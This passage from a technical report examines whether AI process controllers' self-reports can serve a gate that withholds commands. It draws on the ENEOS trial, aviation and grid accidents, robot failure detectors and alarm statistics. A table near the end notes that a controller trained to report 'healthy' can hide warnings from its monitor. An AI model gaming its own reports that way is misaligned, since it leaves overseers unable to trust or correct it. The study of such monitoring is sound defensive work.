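The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited its commands, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed in force. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation, and the companies had planned in advance how to respond to a malfunction.

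Engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, after which the trial resumed with the same model and continued for about a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and according to Yokogawa (2023) the tower used 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS then formally adopted the model.

All these figures come from the two companies, and a tower that needs attention every 15 minutes is an easy place to start. Still, four years is a long time for a controller that nobody has formally verified, and the record is evidence against requiring a person to approve every command. ENEOS kept a human in the loop while gathering evidence about the model, then moved people into a supervisory role. It kept all its conventional safeguards, and the companies' accounts do not mention a self-report, so opponents of self-reports could cite ENEOS as readily as supporters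 of direct AI control could.

ENEOS chose AI for the Yokkaichi tower because conventional automation could not do the job, so unlike the town's tank, the tower has no simple rule to fall back on. If the AI stopped, an operator would have to balance two valves by hand, and the longer the AI works well, the fewer people will have done that recently. Masataka Masutani, ENEOS's head of production technology, named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe problems.

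### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. In this report's terms, a controller detected that its inputs were unreliable and handed over to people. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The plane crashed four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

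The final report (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, describes what followed. At first the crew had to do very little, because the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute and an aircraft in level cruise stays close to level if the pilot holds its attitude and thrust steady. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall and never carried out the recovery manoeuvre.

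Part of the trouble was that neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, or for flying the aircraft by hand there. The autopilot flew that phase on nearly every flight, and it disconnected at night, in turbulence, when the instruments disagreed. A controller that hands over when it is unreliable will tend to do so at such moments, because the conditions it can't handle are often difficult for people too.

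The flight computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but nothing in the cockpit showed this clearly. The crew could see that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had to work out why from a series of secondary messages. Anyone designing a self-report would recognise this problem, because the system had detected the cause of the disconnection but reported only the disconnection.

The stall warning then failed in a confusing way. It needed a valid measurement of the angle at which the air met the wings, and the computers treated that measurement as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. After sounding continuously for 54 seconds, the warning stopped because the stall had become so deep that the measured airspeed dropped below that limit. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. Pilots can easily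 take silence to mean that there is no stall, when here it meant that there was no valid data. A gate avoids this problem by treating a missing report as a bad one, and a display for people needs the same rule.

Flight 447 is evidence against making a surprised person the first fallback. It doesn't show that the autopilot should have stayed engaged, because the autopilot had no reliable airspeed data, but a fallback that held attitude and thrust for a minute might have been enough. The accident does little to weaken the case for human authority over slower decisions.

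### Alarms and lost practice

A self-report sent to an operator joins a queue of other alarms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion on 24 July 1994. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read them, let alone decide which one matters.

The US alarm standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most that is manageable. One AI controller that raised three false warnings a day would be tolerable, but an operator watching thirty such controllers would get ninety. CISA and its partners warn that mistaken AI alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. In their worked example of an AI purchase, false alarms must be rare and come with enough context to act on. An alarm system can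 also fail by going silent, as one did in Ohio before the 2003 blackout.

Most self-reports should therefore not trigger an alarm. If the gate has already switched the tank to the fallback controller and the level is steady, a log entry is enough. The operator needs an alert when they have to make a decision, or when the fallback controller is nearing the limit of what it can correct.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the deeper difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must step in when something unusual happens. Stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did, and automation has removed the routine work that kept the operator in practice. People are also bad at watching a reliable machine for hours.

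A survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, suggests that few organisations could manage for long without their automation. Only 15% of respondents said that their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a US industry group, cited the figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

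SANS runs such a survey every year, and the figure is not in the 2025 edition. Judging by the dates, it probably comes from the 2026 edition, which a webcast covered on 10 November, a week before the coalition's report (SANS Institute, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, 2026).

The 15% is compatible with the results of older surveys, since it is much easier to have a plan than to run a plant by hand for more than two days. According to the SANS Institute, 56% of organisations in 2023 had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals and found that only a third of organisations tested or simulated the recovery of their OT, and that 16% never formally tested their resilience plans.

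The figure is weaker evidence about AI controllers than it seems. It comes from surveys of security staff, who have cyberattacks in mind, and an attack may disable screens, networks and records together, while losing one AI controller leaves all of those working. The wording also excludes an organisation that could keep running partially, or fully for 40 hours. For the town's waterworks, it would be more useful to know whether the person on the night shift has ever filled the tank by hand.

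Operators at ENEOS or the waterworks could stay in practice by running the process manually for one shift a month, at a quiet time, and managers could record how well it went. The plant would give up some of the AI's savings on those days. CISA and its partners likewise value human oversight partly because it keeps people trained for an emergency.

### How long the operator has, and what to show

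Referring a command to a person works only if the person can respond before the plant reaches a harmful state. Suppose the operator of the town's tank needs one minute to notice an alert, five to find the cause and two to decide, and the valve then takes a minute to close, for a total of nine minutes. On the morning when the outlet meter failed, the AI controller's command for an inflow of 12 would have filled the tank in seven minutes. If the gate holds the valve at 8 while it waits, the operator has about 17 minutes, which leaves nearly eight to spare.

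So the gate has to take a safe enough action before requesting a human decision. On the narrow tank, where water at 8.6 m can reach the top in 70 seconds, there is no point in requesting one at all. People can still have the last word on such a plant by setting the gate's limits beforehand and deciding when the AI may resume control.

An operator who does have time needs more than the word "unreliable". For the failed outlet meter, a usable display would show the answers to the questions below.

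| The operator's question | Display at 06:54 |
|---|---|
| What did the gate do? | Withheld the AI controller's command to raise the inflow from 8 to 12 |
| Why? | No data from the outlet meter since 06:51, so the demand forecast is out of date |
| What is the equipment doing now? | Measured inflow 8 cubic metres a minute |
| Which readings are sound? | Level 9.0 m, and a second sensor agrees |
| How long is left? | Rising 6 cm a minute, overflow in about 17 minutes |
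| What happens if nobody acts? | The fallback controller takes over at 9.65 m, at about 07:05 |
| What are the options? | Approve the command, enter another inflow, or hand over to the fallback controller now |

The time left should be calculated from the measured rise in the level, because calculating it from inflow and outflow would require the meter that has just failed. The measured rise also gives the missing outflow, since a tank that takes in 8 cubic metres a minute and gains 3 must be losing 5. With that figure on the screen, an operator can see within a minute that the morning rush has not started.

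The third row also needs a measurement. In the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. A gate that withholds a command adds another opportunity for this mistake, because what the AI asked for, what the gate sent and what the valve did can all differ.

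### Who answers for a withheld command

Suppose the hydrants are open again, with the level at 7 m and the town drawing 20 cubic metres a minute. The AI controller reports itself constrained and commands the full inflow of 15, but a badly designed gate withholds any command that comes with a warning, so the valve stays at 5. The tank loses 30 cm a minute instead of 10, and the fire crew runs out of water after 23 minutes instead of 70.

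The supplier can point out that both the command and the report were right. The engineer who wrote the gate's rule can point to the operator, who had 23 minutes to override it. The operator may have had forty other alarms. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

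CISA and its partners say that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and they advise owners to settle in advance what they expect of data owners, model developers and users. Yokogawa's published table of roles for the first ENEOS trial shows such a division. The plant's owner evaluated the safety of the AI control system and considered the safety systems around it, while Yokogawa built and maintained the AI. This division seems right, since the owner understands the site's hazards and can refuse to switch the system on.

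Responsibility should also depend on how much time there is to decide. It is fair to hold an operator responsible for a decision made with a clear display and twenty minutes to think. When the gate has to act within seconds, the people who approved its rules should be responsible for the outcome, even if the operator has an override button.

An investigator needs evidence to tell these cases apart, and a withheld command leaves very little. The plant's ordinary records would show that the valve stayed at 5 throughout the fire, as they would if the AI controller had never sent a different command. The gate therefore has to store the rejected command, the self-report that came with it, the rule it applied, and what the operator's screen showed at the time.

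## Whether self-reports warn of failure in unfamiliar conditions

If gates stored their rejected commands and the accompanying self-reports, engineers could eventually count how often the warnings were right. But most of those records would come from ordinary conditions, and people disagree about self-reports mainly in unusual ones. Distribution shift is a change that makes operating conditions differ from those in the training data, such as a drought, a new pump or a drifting sensor. Warnings matter most during such a shift, because an AI controller is most likely to fail then. Engineers also know least about how the warnings will perform during a shift, because they tuned the software that computes them under ordinary conditions.

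Supporters of self-reports think warning of failure may be easier than controlling the plant. A controller that can't work out the right inflow during a drought might still detect that its inputs are unusual. Sceptics reply that a network can be most confident where it has no training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose one part of the tank's AI controller estimates the probability that the morning rush has started. It trained on draws between 4 and 14 cubic metres a minute and learned the formula

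probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (draw − 9))).

The formula gives a 50% probability that a rush has started when the draw is 9, and 92% when it is 14. One night a water main bursts and the outlet meter reads 30. The formula now gives 99.997%, although no rush has started and the training data contained nothing like this.

Large networks often behave in the same way. Many of them consist of straight-line functions joined at bends. Beyond the last bend, the network's internal score usually keeps rising or falling in a straight line, so the probability calculated from it approaches 0 or 1. Training penalises wrong answers only on the training examples, so it does not make the line flatten out further from them.

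Comparing the outputs of several networks, as BCOOLER does, is a partial remedy, but its value depends on which outputs are compared. For example, two networks that learned slopes of 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.5 would give probabilities of 82% and 97% at a draw of 14, but 99.8% and almost exactly 100% at a draw of 30. The probabilities get closer even though the underlying scores get further apart, so a gate that compared probabilities would measure more agreement as the water main emptied. BCOOLER avoids this problem because its networks predict sensor readings, which have no ceiling at 100%.

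Or states the general rule as a formula in which a high probability under the model never implies that the gate should authorise the action.

### When the conformal guarantee weakens

The conformal p-value seems to offer a way around overconfidence, because it needs only a score that ranks situations by strangeness. Its limit on false alarms depends on the calibration examples and the new situation being exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new situation's score is then equally likely to take any rank, so it lands in the top 1% about one time in a hundred.

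A control loop breaks this condition because each command changes the data that comes next. Suppose engineers calibrate the tank's strangeness score on records from when the fallback controller was in charge and the level stayed near 8 m. The AI controller then takes over and correctly fills the tank to 9 m before each morning rush. The strangeness score now rises every morning even when nothing is wrong, and the false-alarm rate could be far above 1%.

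The engineers could recalibrate the threshold using records from mornings when the AI controller was in charge. But the gate has been interrupting the controller on the most unusual mornings, so those records cover mostly calm ones, and the new threshold would be stricter than the last.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a failure detector for robots. It sets the detector's threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks, and acknowledges that the exchangeability assumption holds only "approximately" on new tasks. However, the scores of successful runs looked similar on familiar and new tasks, which suggested that the thresholds carried over well in practice. Results from other robot experiments were less encouraging.

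### Failure detectors for robots

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Robot arms are convenient to test because researchers can let them drop things hundreds of times. They also fail often. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed at 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but, without further training, at only 30 to 60% of unfamiliar ones.

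The *SAFE* detector is a small network that reads the internal values of a vision-language-action model (VLA) just before they are converted into movements. It learns from runs labelled as successes or failures and adds less than a millisecond to each decision. The test compared it with other signals, both on tasks used in its training and on tasks held out of it. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for random guessing.

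| Signal, averaged over simulated tests | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small network reading the VLA's internal features | 81% | 78% |
| Distance to earlier runs, by nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81% | 74% |
| Distance to earlier runs, scaled by normal variation (Mahalanobis) | 80% | 67% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| The VLA's own probabilities, best version | 56% | 62% |

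The bottom row shows the simplest kind of self-report, in which a controller passes on its own probabilities. These predicted failure little better than chance, though the result covers only the two VLAs that produce such probabilities. The top row shows that the same models did contain information about their failures, which a second network could learn to extract. Engineers need examples of failure to train that network. A waterworks can't flood a town to collect them, so it would depend on a simulator.

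The performance of distance scores dropped the most on unseen tasks. In one simulated setting, the Mahalanobis score fell from 88% to 53%. A new task differs from the old ones whether or not the robot is about to fail at it, so distance alone can't distinguish an unfamiliar task from an impending failure.

The 78% doesn't show whether warnings came in time to prevent failure, because the test used the highest score each run reached at any point, including after the robot had made its mistake. In two examples of failure on a real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. A robot can pick up a dropped pot, but a gate cannot prevent an overflow if the alarm comes after it.

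Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the timing problem in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. People marked the moment of failure in each failed run, either the first obvious mistake or the point where progress had stalled enough to need help. The team suspected that training on data from after this moment teaches a detector to recognise robots that have already failed, so they tried cutting the training data off there. They counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the moment of failure. On unseen tasks, their detector scored up to 30% higher than the strongest learned alternative on a summary measure of early detection.

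Podolinsky and colleagues also set two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. A statistical procedure searches for an alarm threshold that meets both with high probability. If it finds one, it certifies that threshold. They repeated this for several detectors.

| Share of certified runs in which the targets held | New detector | Earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|
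| Both targets | 100% | 57 to 71% |
| False-alarm target, on unseen tasks | 40 to 86% | 0 to 21% |

The second row is the best direct measurement of how distribution shift affects a promised error rate. Even the new detector missed its false-alarm target in 14% of certified runs at best and 60% at worst, and the earlier detectors nearly always missed it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that thresholds transfer well, although two sets of scores can look alike on a graph and still differ enough at the threshold to miss the target.

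The new detector also predicts which of ten kinds of failure will occur, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen tasks, its top three guesses included the right kind up to 44% more often than if it had always guessed the most common kinds. An AI controller in a plant could send this prediction as the reason for its warning.

Changing the scene can worsen failure detection as much as changing the task. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. It scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. With one VLA, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.41. Training and calibrating the detector on runs with deliberate disturbances raised this to 0.54. Both scores are below the 0.73 that would come from flagging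 every run as a failure.

The comparison puts the detectors at a slight disadvantage. About 58% of the runs must have failed for the indiscriminate alarm to score so well, and the detectors' scores are averages over nine settings, some deliberately chosen to raise fewer alarms. With a second VLA, the improved detector beat the indiscriminate alarm by 0.81 to 0.77. Still, on one robot, a detector that looked useful in the laboratory became worse than no detector after the scenery changed, and its output would not have revealed this.

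The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two failure scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. Across six real-world tasks, each score alone worked well on some, but only the combination worked well on nearly all. As with any gate that combines checks this way, the combination also raises more false alarms.

### Warnings on a simulated power grid

An older test more closely resembles control-room work. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid for up to a week at a time, in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a power line about once a day. The agents could see the whole grid and raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their actions.

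An alarm counted only if it came between ten minutes and an hour before a blackout, because an operator needs time to study the problem but can't stay on alert all day. Each alarm also drew on the operator's "attention budget", which allowed at most three alarms in quick succession and refilled by one and a half alarms a day. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the budget as a guard against overactive agents.

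| | Winning agent | Second-placed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Time from best valid alarm to blackout | 20 to 45 minutes | 15 to 45 minutes |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Half an hour would be ample warning for the operator of the town's tank. The winning agent failed to give a valid warning of three blackouts. In each case, its best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. These blackouts often came soon after the loss of a high-voltage line, which the agent could not have foreseen.

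The winner's alarm is a real self-report. The winner searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overloaded line, and raised the alarm only if it found none. The grid readings alone would not have shown that the search had failed.

Most of the winner's alarms were not followed by a blackout. It ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, so at 0.63 alarms a day it must have raised roughly 80, and only five blackouts had a valid alarm. Some of the others may have been reasonable warnings of trouble that the agent then resolved. An operator who studied the grid for half an hour after every alarm would have found a blackout coming about one time in sixteen.

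Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to choose its actions. Neither finished any of the 24 month-long scenarios. The best rule gave a valid alarm before 21 of the idle agent's 24 failures, but before only 13 of the second agent's. The second agent had already dealt with the obvious problems that made the idle agent fail, so its remaining failures were harder to predict. The detection rate is therefore likely to fall when engineers improve a controller, and a rate measured on an earlier version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the new one.

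### Language models that guess

An agent built on a language model can write its confidence next to each command, for example "raise the inflow to 12, 90% sure". These statements are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the commands marked 90% turn out to be right. The model's own probabilities did badly on the robots, but that result doesn't show whether stated confidence would also do badly, because the probabilities come from inside the network and stated confidence is text the model writes.

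Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a related measure of how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

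| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |

This test uses factual questions, but the tank's controller rarely has to recall a fact. It does have to judge whether a meter reading is plausible. A model that readily reports uncertainty about a date might still command a valve without reporting any, and the reverse is possible too.

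The figures show that knowledge and restraint are separate qualities. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which can be combined with the hallucination rate to calculate both percentages. Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and 5% wrong. A waterworks that chose between them by the number of correct answers would get Opus 5.5, which guesses more. Size is not a reliable guide to restraint either, since a small model called LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, according to Artificial Analysis.

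The rate also changes between versions. It rose from 4% in Gemini 4 Argon to 11% in Carbon, and from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. An update from the supplier can therefore change what "90% sure" means, just as retraining can change the meaning of any confidence score.

### How often a warning is right

A detector can have excellent error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 command in 10,000 is bad, that the self-report flags 95% of bad commands, and that it also flags 1% of good ones. Out of a million commands:

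- 100 are bad, and the report flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are good, and the report flags 9,999 of them.

If the gate withholds every flagged command, it withholds 10,094, of which 95 (about 1 in 106) are bad. A controller that acts every five minutes would cause nearly three false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every five weeks.

In general, if a share b of commands is bad, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the chance that a flagged command is bad is

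p = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Podolinsky and colleagues likewise add a bound on the probability of failure after an alarm, because detection and false-alarm rates alone are hard for a user to interpret. The robot experiments can make detectors look better than they would in a plant, because the robots fail often. The table holds the detection rate d at 95% and the false-alarm rate f at 1%.

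| Share of commands that are bad | Chance that a flagged command is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many robot tests | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

For half the alarms to be right when 1 command in 10,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A conformal p-value that low needs at least about 10,500 calibration examples. The tank's controller produces that many in just over five weeks, but successive readings are so alike that collecting enough data would take much longer.

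Distribution shift can raise the share of alarms that are right by making bad commands more common, or lower it by making false alarms more common. On the morning after a pump replacement, perhaps 1 command in 100 is bad. If the detector kept its error rates, nearly half of its alarms would now be right, which would support the case for self-reports. But if the false-alarm rate also rose from 1% to 10%, only 1 alarm in 11 would be right. The robot results suggest that the false-alarm rate is likely to rise by some amount, so a gate's designers can't assume that warnings become more trustworthy just because conditions have become more dangerous.

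Even if only 1 warning in 106 is correct, a command that triggers a warning is about 94 times more likely to be bad than it was before the warning. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a command flagged by both would have a 47% chance of being bad. A plant monitor can serve as the second check if it doesn't read the same faulty sensor as the controller.

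### The threshold for withholding

Whether 1 in 106 is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a command would do harm, W the cost of blocking a good command and H the harm from passing a bad one. Withholding costs (1 − p) × W on average, because it is a mistake only if the command was good. Passing costs p × H. The gate should withhold when

p × H > (1 − p) × W,

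which rearranges to

p > W / (W + H).

Suppose that blocking a good command wastes $20 of electricity and that an overflow costs $20,000. The gate should then withhold any command whose chance of being bad exceeds 20/20,020, or about 0.1%. A flagged command has a 0.9% chance of being bad, so the gate should withhold it, even though 105 out of 106 flagged commands are good. Over a million commands, the false alarms cost about $200,000 and the correct alarms prevent $1.9 million of damage.

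Now suppose a factory uses the water and each blocked command interrupts production, costing $500. The threshold rises to 2.4%, so the gate should pass flagged commands unless there is other evidence against them. Withholding them all would cost $5 million to prevent the same $1.9 million in overflow costs. With these error rates, withholding all flagged commands and passing them all cost the same when an overflow costs about 105 times as much as a needless block.

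A self-report doesn't need to be right often to be worth acting on if acting on it is cheap. In the $20 case, withholding the command would still be the better choice even if the true chance were one-ninth of what the engineers estimated. Close to the break-even point, a modest error in the estimate reverses the decision, and distribution shift can easily cause one.

W is also hard to estimate, because it includes the operator's time and patience and changes with the state of the plant. When the hydrants are open, blocking a good command to open the valve could lead to the loss of a building. The formula holds only if withholding a command prevents the harm, and withholding doesn't prevent it when a tank's valve is already too far open. H should therefore count only the damage that the gate's alternative would avoid.

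### A test that would settle the disagreement

A fair test would use conditions that nobody had tuned the detector for. *FailureSpot* (2026), another detector for robots, is a good example. It used three tasks for training and calibration and held back seven for the test. In a plant, engineers would hold back whole kinds of trouble, such as worn valves, drifting sensors or an unusual season. They would finalize the controller, the detector and the alarm threshold before the test began.

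They would then compare three gates on the same events. One would use only a plant monitor. The second would add the controller's self-report. The third would add an outside detector with the same sensor data but no access to the controller's internals. The third gate is needed because the benefit of an early warning, as in the RADICS traffic test, may depend little on looking inside the controller. The engineers would adjust all three to interrupt the same number of good commands on ordinary days. They would then measure how many harmful events each caught in time for the fallback controller to recover, and how often each gave a false alarm once conditions had changed.

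The main obstacle to testing a detector is that failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them, engineers would need to see it catch 59 in a row. At 1 bad command in 10,000, one controller would take more than five and a half years to produce 59 failures, and the test needs that many for each kind of trouble. Most would have to come from a simulator or from faults that engineers introduce on purpose. Engineers would also need to run the detector in shadow mode at many sites to check that the false-alarm rates are realistic.

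The controller's report would be worth using in a gate if the second gate caught clearly more harmful events than the third, without more false alarms, when tested on problems new to both. If the two did equally well, engineers could get the same warning from outside the controller and test it without trusting the controller's reports.

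## Whether a gate can believe the report it receives

A detector outside the controller would still have to send its warning to the gate as a message, and any message can be wrong, late or missing. The gate can't distinguish a false "healthy" report from a true one, because the two are identical. The table shows how a report can mislead the gate on the town's tank.

| Problem | Example | Consequence | Main remedy |
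|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller crashes and sends nothing | The gate has no evidence about the latest command | Treat silence as a bad report after a short grace period |
| Stale | A report from before the outlet meter failed arrives late | An old "healthy" covers a new fault | Match each report to one command and let it expire |
| Falsely healthy | The level sensor sticks at 7 m and the controller notices nothing | The gate loses its early warning | A second measurement that doesn't share the fault |
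| Falsely unhealthy | A technician corrects a sensor and the new readings look strange | The fallback controller takes over needlessly | Count false alarms and confirm doubtful ones with another check |
| Misread | The gate takes severity 3 as the mildest level when it is the worst | A correct report leads to the wrong action | One fixed format, tested with sender and receiver together |
| Tampered with | An intruder changes "unreliable" to "healthy" | A false report arrives when it does the most harm | Authenticate the message |
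| Shaped by training | The controller has learned that "healthy" gets its commands carried out | Warnings disappear in the cases where the gate needs them | Compute the report outside the trained network |

Careful message design can nearly eliminate missing, stale and misread reports, since the gate can check for them without any information about water. False reports are harder to catch because they arrive on time and in the right format.

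Under the asymmetric rule, a false "healthy" report deprives the gate only of its early warning. The rule gives much less protection against a false "unhealthy" report, because the fallback controller is not always the safer choice. Suppose the hydrants are drawing 20 cubic metres a minute, the tank level is 7 m, and the AI controller is correctly holding the valve fully open, which gives an inflow of 15 cubic metres a minute. A false "unhealthy" report switches control to the fallback controller, which cuts the inflow to 6 and raises it only as the level drops. The tank then empties in about 35 minutes instead of 70.

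The next three accidents, which did not involve AI, are useful here because official inquiries worked out in detail how a status signal failed and what the equipment or operators did as a result.

### A wrong height with no warning flag

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Schiphol airport near Amsterdam. Its autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, was holding the speed. As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the left of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, began to show −8 feet. According to *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), an account of the official report, the altimeter's computer did not flag this reading as an error, and investigators never found out why. The autothrottle treated the reading as valid, switched to a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown, and cut the thrust to idle.

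The right-hand autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell. The crew were busy with the landing checklist and did not react until the stall warning went off at 460 feet. The first officer then pushed the thrust levers a little over halfway forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. By the time the captain applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) counted nine dead and 120 injured.

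The Board concluded that if the altimeter had flagged its error, the autothrottle would have used the right-hand altimeter instead. But Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board ten months before its final report, describes the autothrottle as taking its height only from the left-hand altimeter. In both accounts, an unflagged reading from one altimeter was enough to cut the thrust.

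A "good" status therefore means only that the sender's own tests found nothing wrong. The receiver can run further tests, and a simple one would have been enough here, because an aircraft can't lose almost 2,000 feet between two readings. The left autopilot did respond to the bad height by not engaging when the crew tried to select it, so two systems on the same aircraft handled the same altimeter differently.

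The crew had noticed that the left altimeter was faulty. According to Dekker, their training and manuals would have led them to believe that flying with the right autopilot protected them, because no document available to pilots explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. The display did not help either, because it showed "RETARD", which was also the label for an ordinary descent mode. An operator who learns that a sensor or a report is wrong needs to know which commands depend on it, and engineers can list those commands on the screen.

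The same aircraft's autothrottle had already switched to landing mode by mistake on each of the two previous days. Turkish Airlines and other operators had treated altimeter faults as a technical nuisance, so nobody told the pilots about them. A waterworks could similarly dismiss a report that is often wrong but has not yet caused an overflow. It should record every disagreement between a report and the plant's measurements, including the harmless ones.

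### Diagnostic data read as flight data

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, at an altitude of about 3,700 m. *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement from the European Space Agency, attributes the loss to the failure of both inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's attitude and motion.

The two units ran the same software, including a routine that aligned them before launch and kept running after lift-off, when the rocket no longer needed it. The routine produced a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, and the resulting error shut down each unit. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed one data cycle later (72 milliseconds, according to BTW Media).

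The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic pattern, in effect a report of its own failure. The on-board computer read the pattern as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, and the self-destruct system fired.

A gate can read an error code as a measurement, because any string of bits can be read as a number. Suppose the tank's level sensor sends 999 when it fails, and the gate expects a level in centimetres. The gate would read this as a water level of 9.99 m and close the valve, perhaps during a fire. To prevent this, the sensor should send its status in a separate field, as Fieldbus devices do, and the gate should reject any value whose status it can't read.

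ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending "best-effort data". This rule is compatible with rejecting bad readings, because a sensor can send its best estimate and mark it as doubtful. A level reading of "7.0 m, uncertain" is more useful than no reading, as long as the receiver takes the uncertainty into account.

### An alarm system that stopped without notice

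On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled while processing an alarm. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

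| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that tripped and reconnected, and the operator dismisses the call |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three high-voltage lines touches a tree and shuts down |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, and its diagnostics find every program running |
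| 15:32 | The second line shuts down |
| 15:41 | The third line shuts down |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

The backup server did not help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. The restart was misleading because the diagnostics confirmed only that the alarm program was running, not that it could produce an alarm. For part of the afternoon, the paper charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew the last value received, so a lost signal looked like a steady grid.

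A common remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A heartbeat might not have helped in Ohio, because a separate part of the program could have kept sending it after the alarm processing stalled. The gate on the tank should instead test the whole reporting chain. Once a minute, for example, it could send the reporting software a made-up record with a missing outlet meter and check that the reply is "unreliable". It would have to label these replies as tests so that they never affected the valve.

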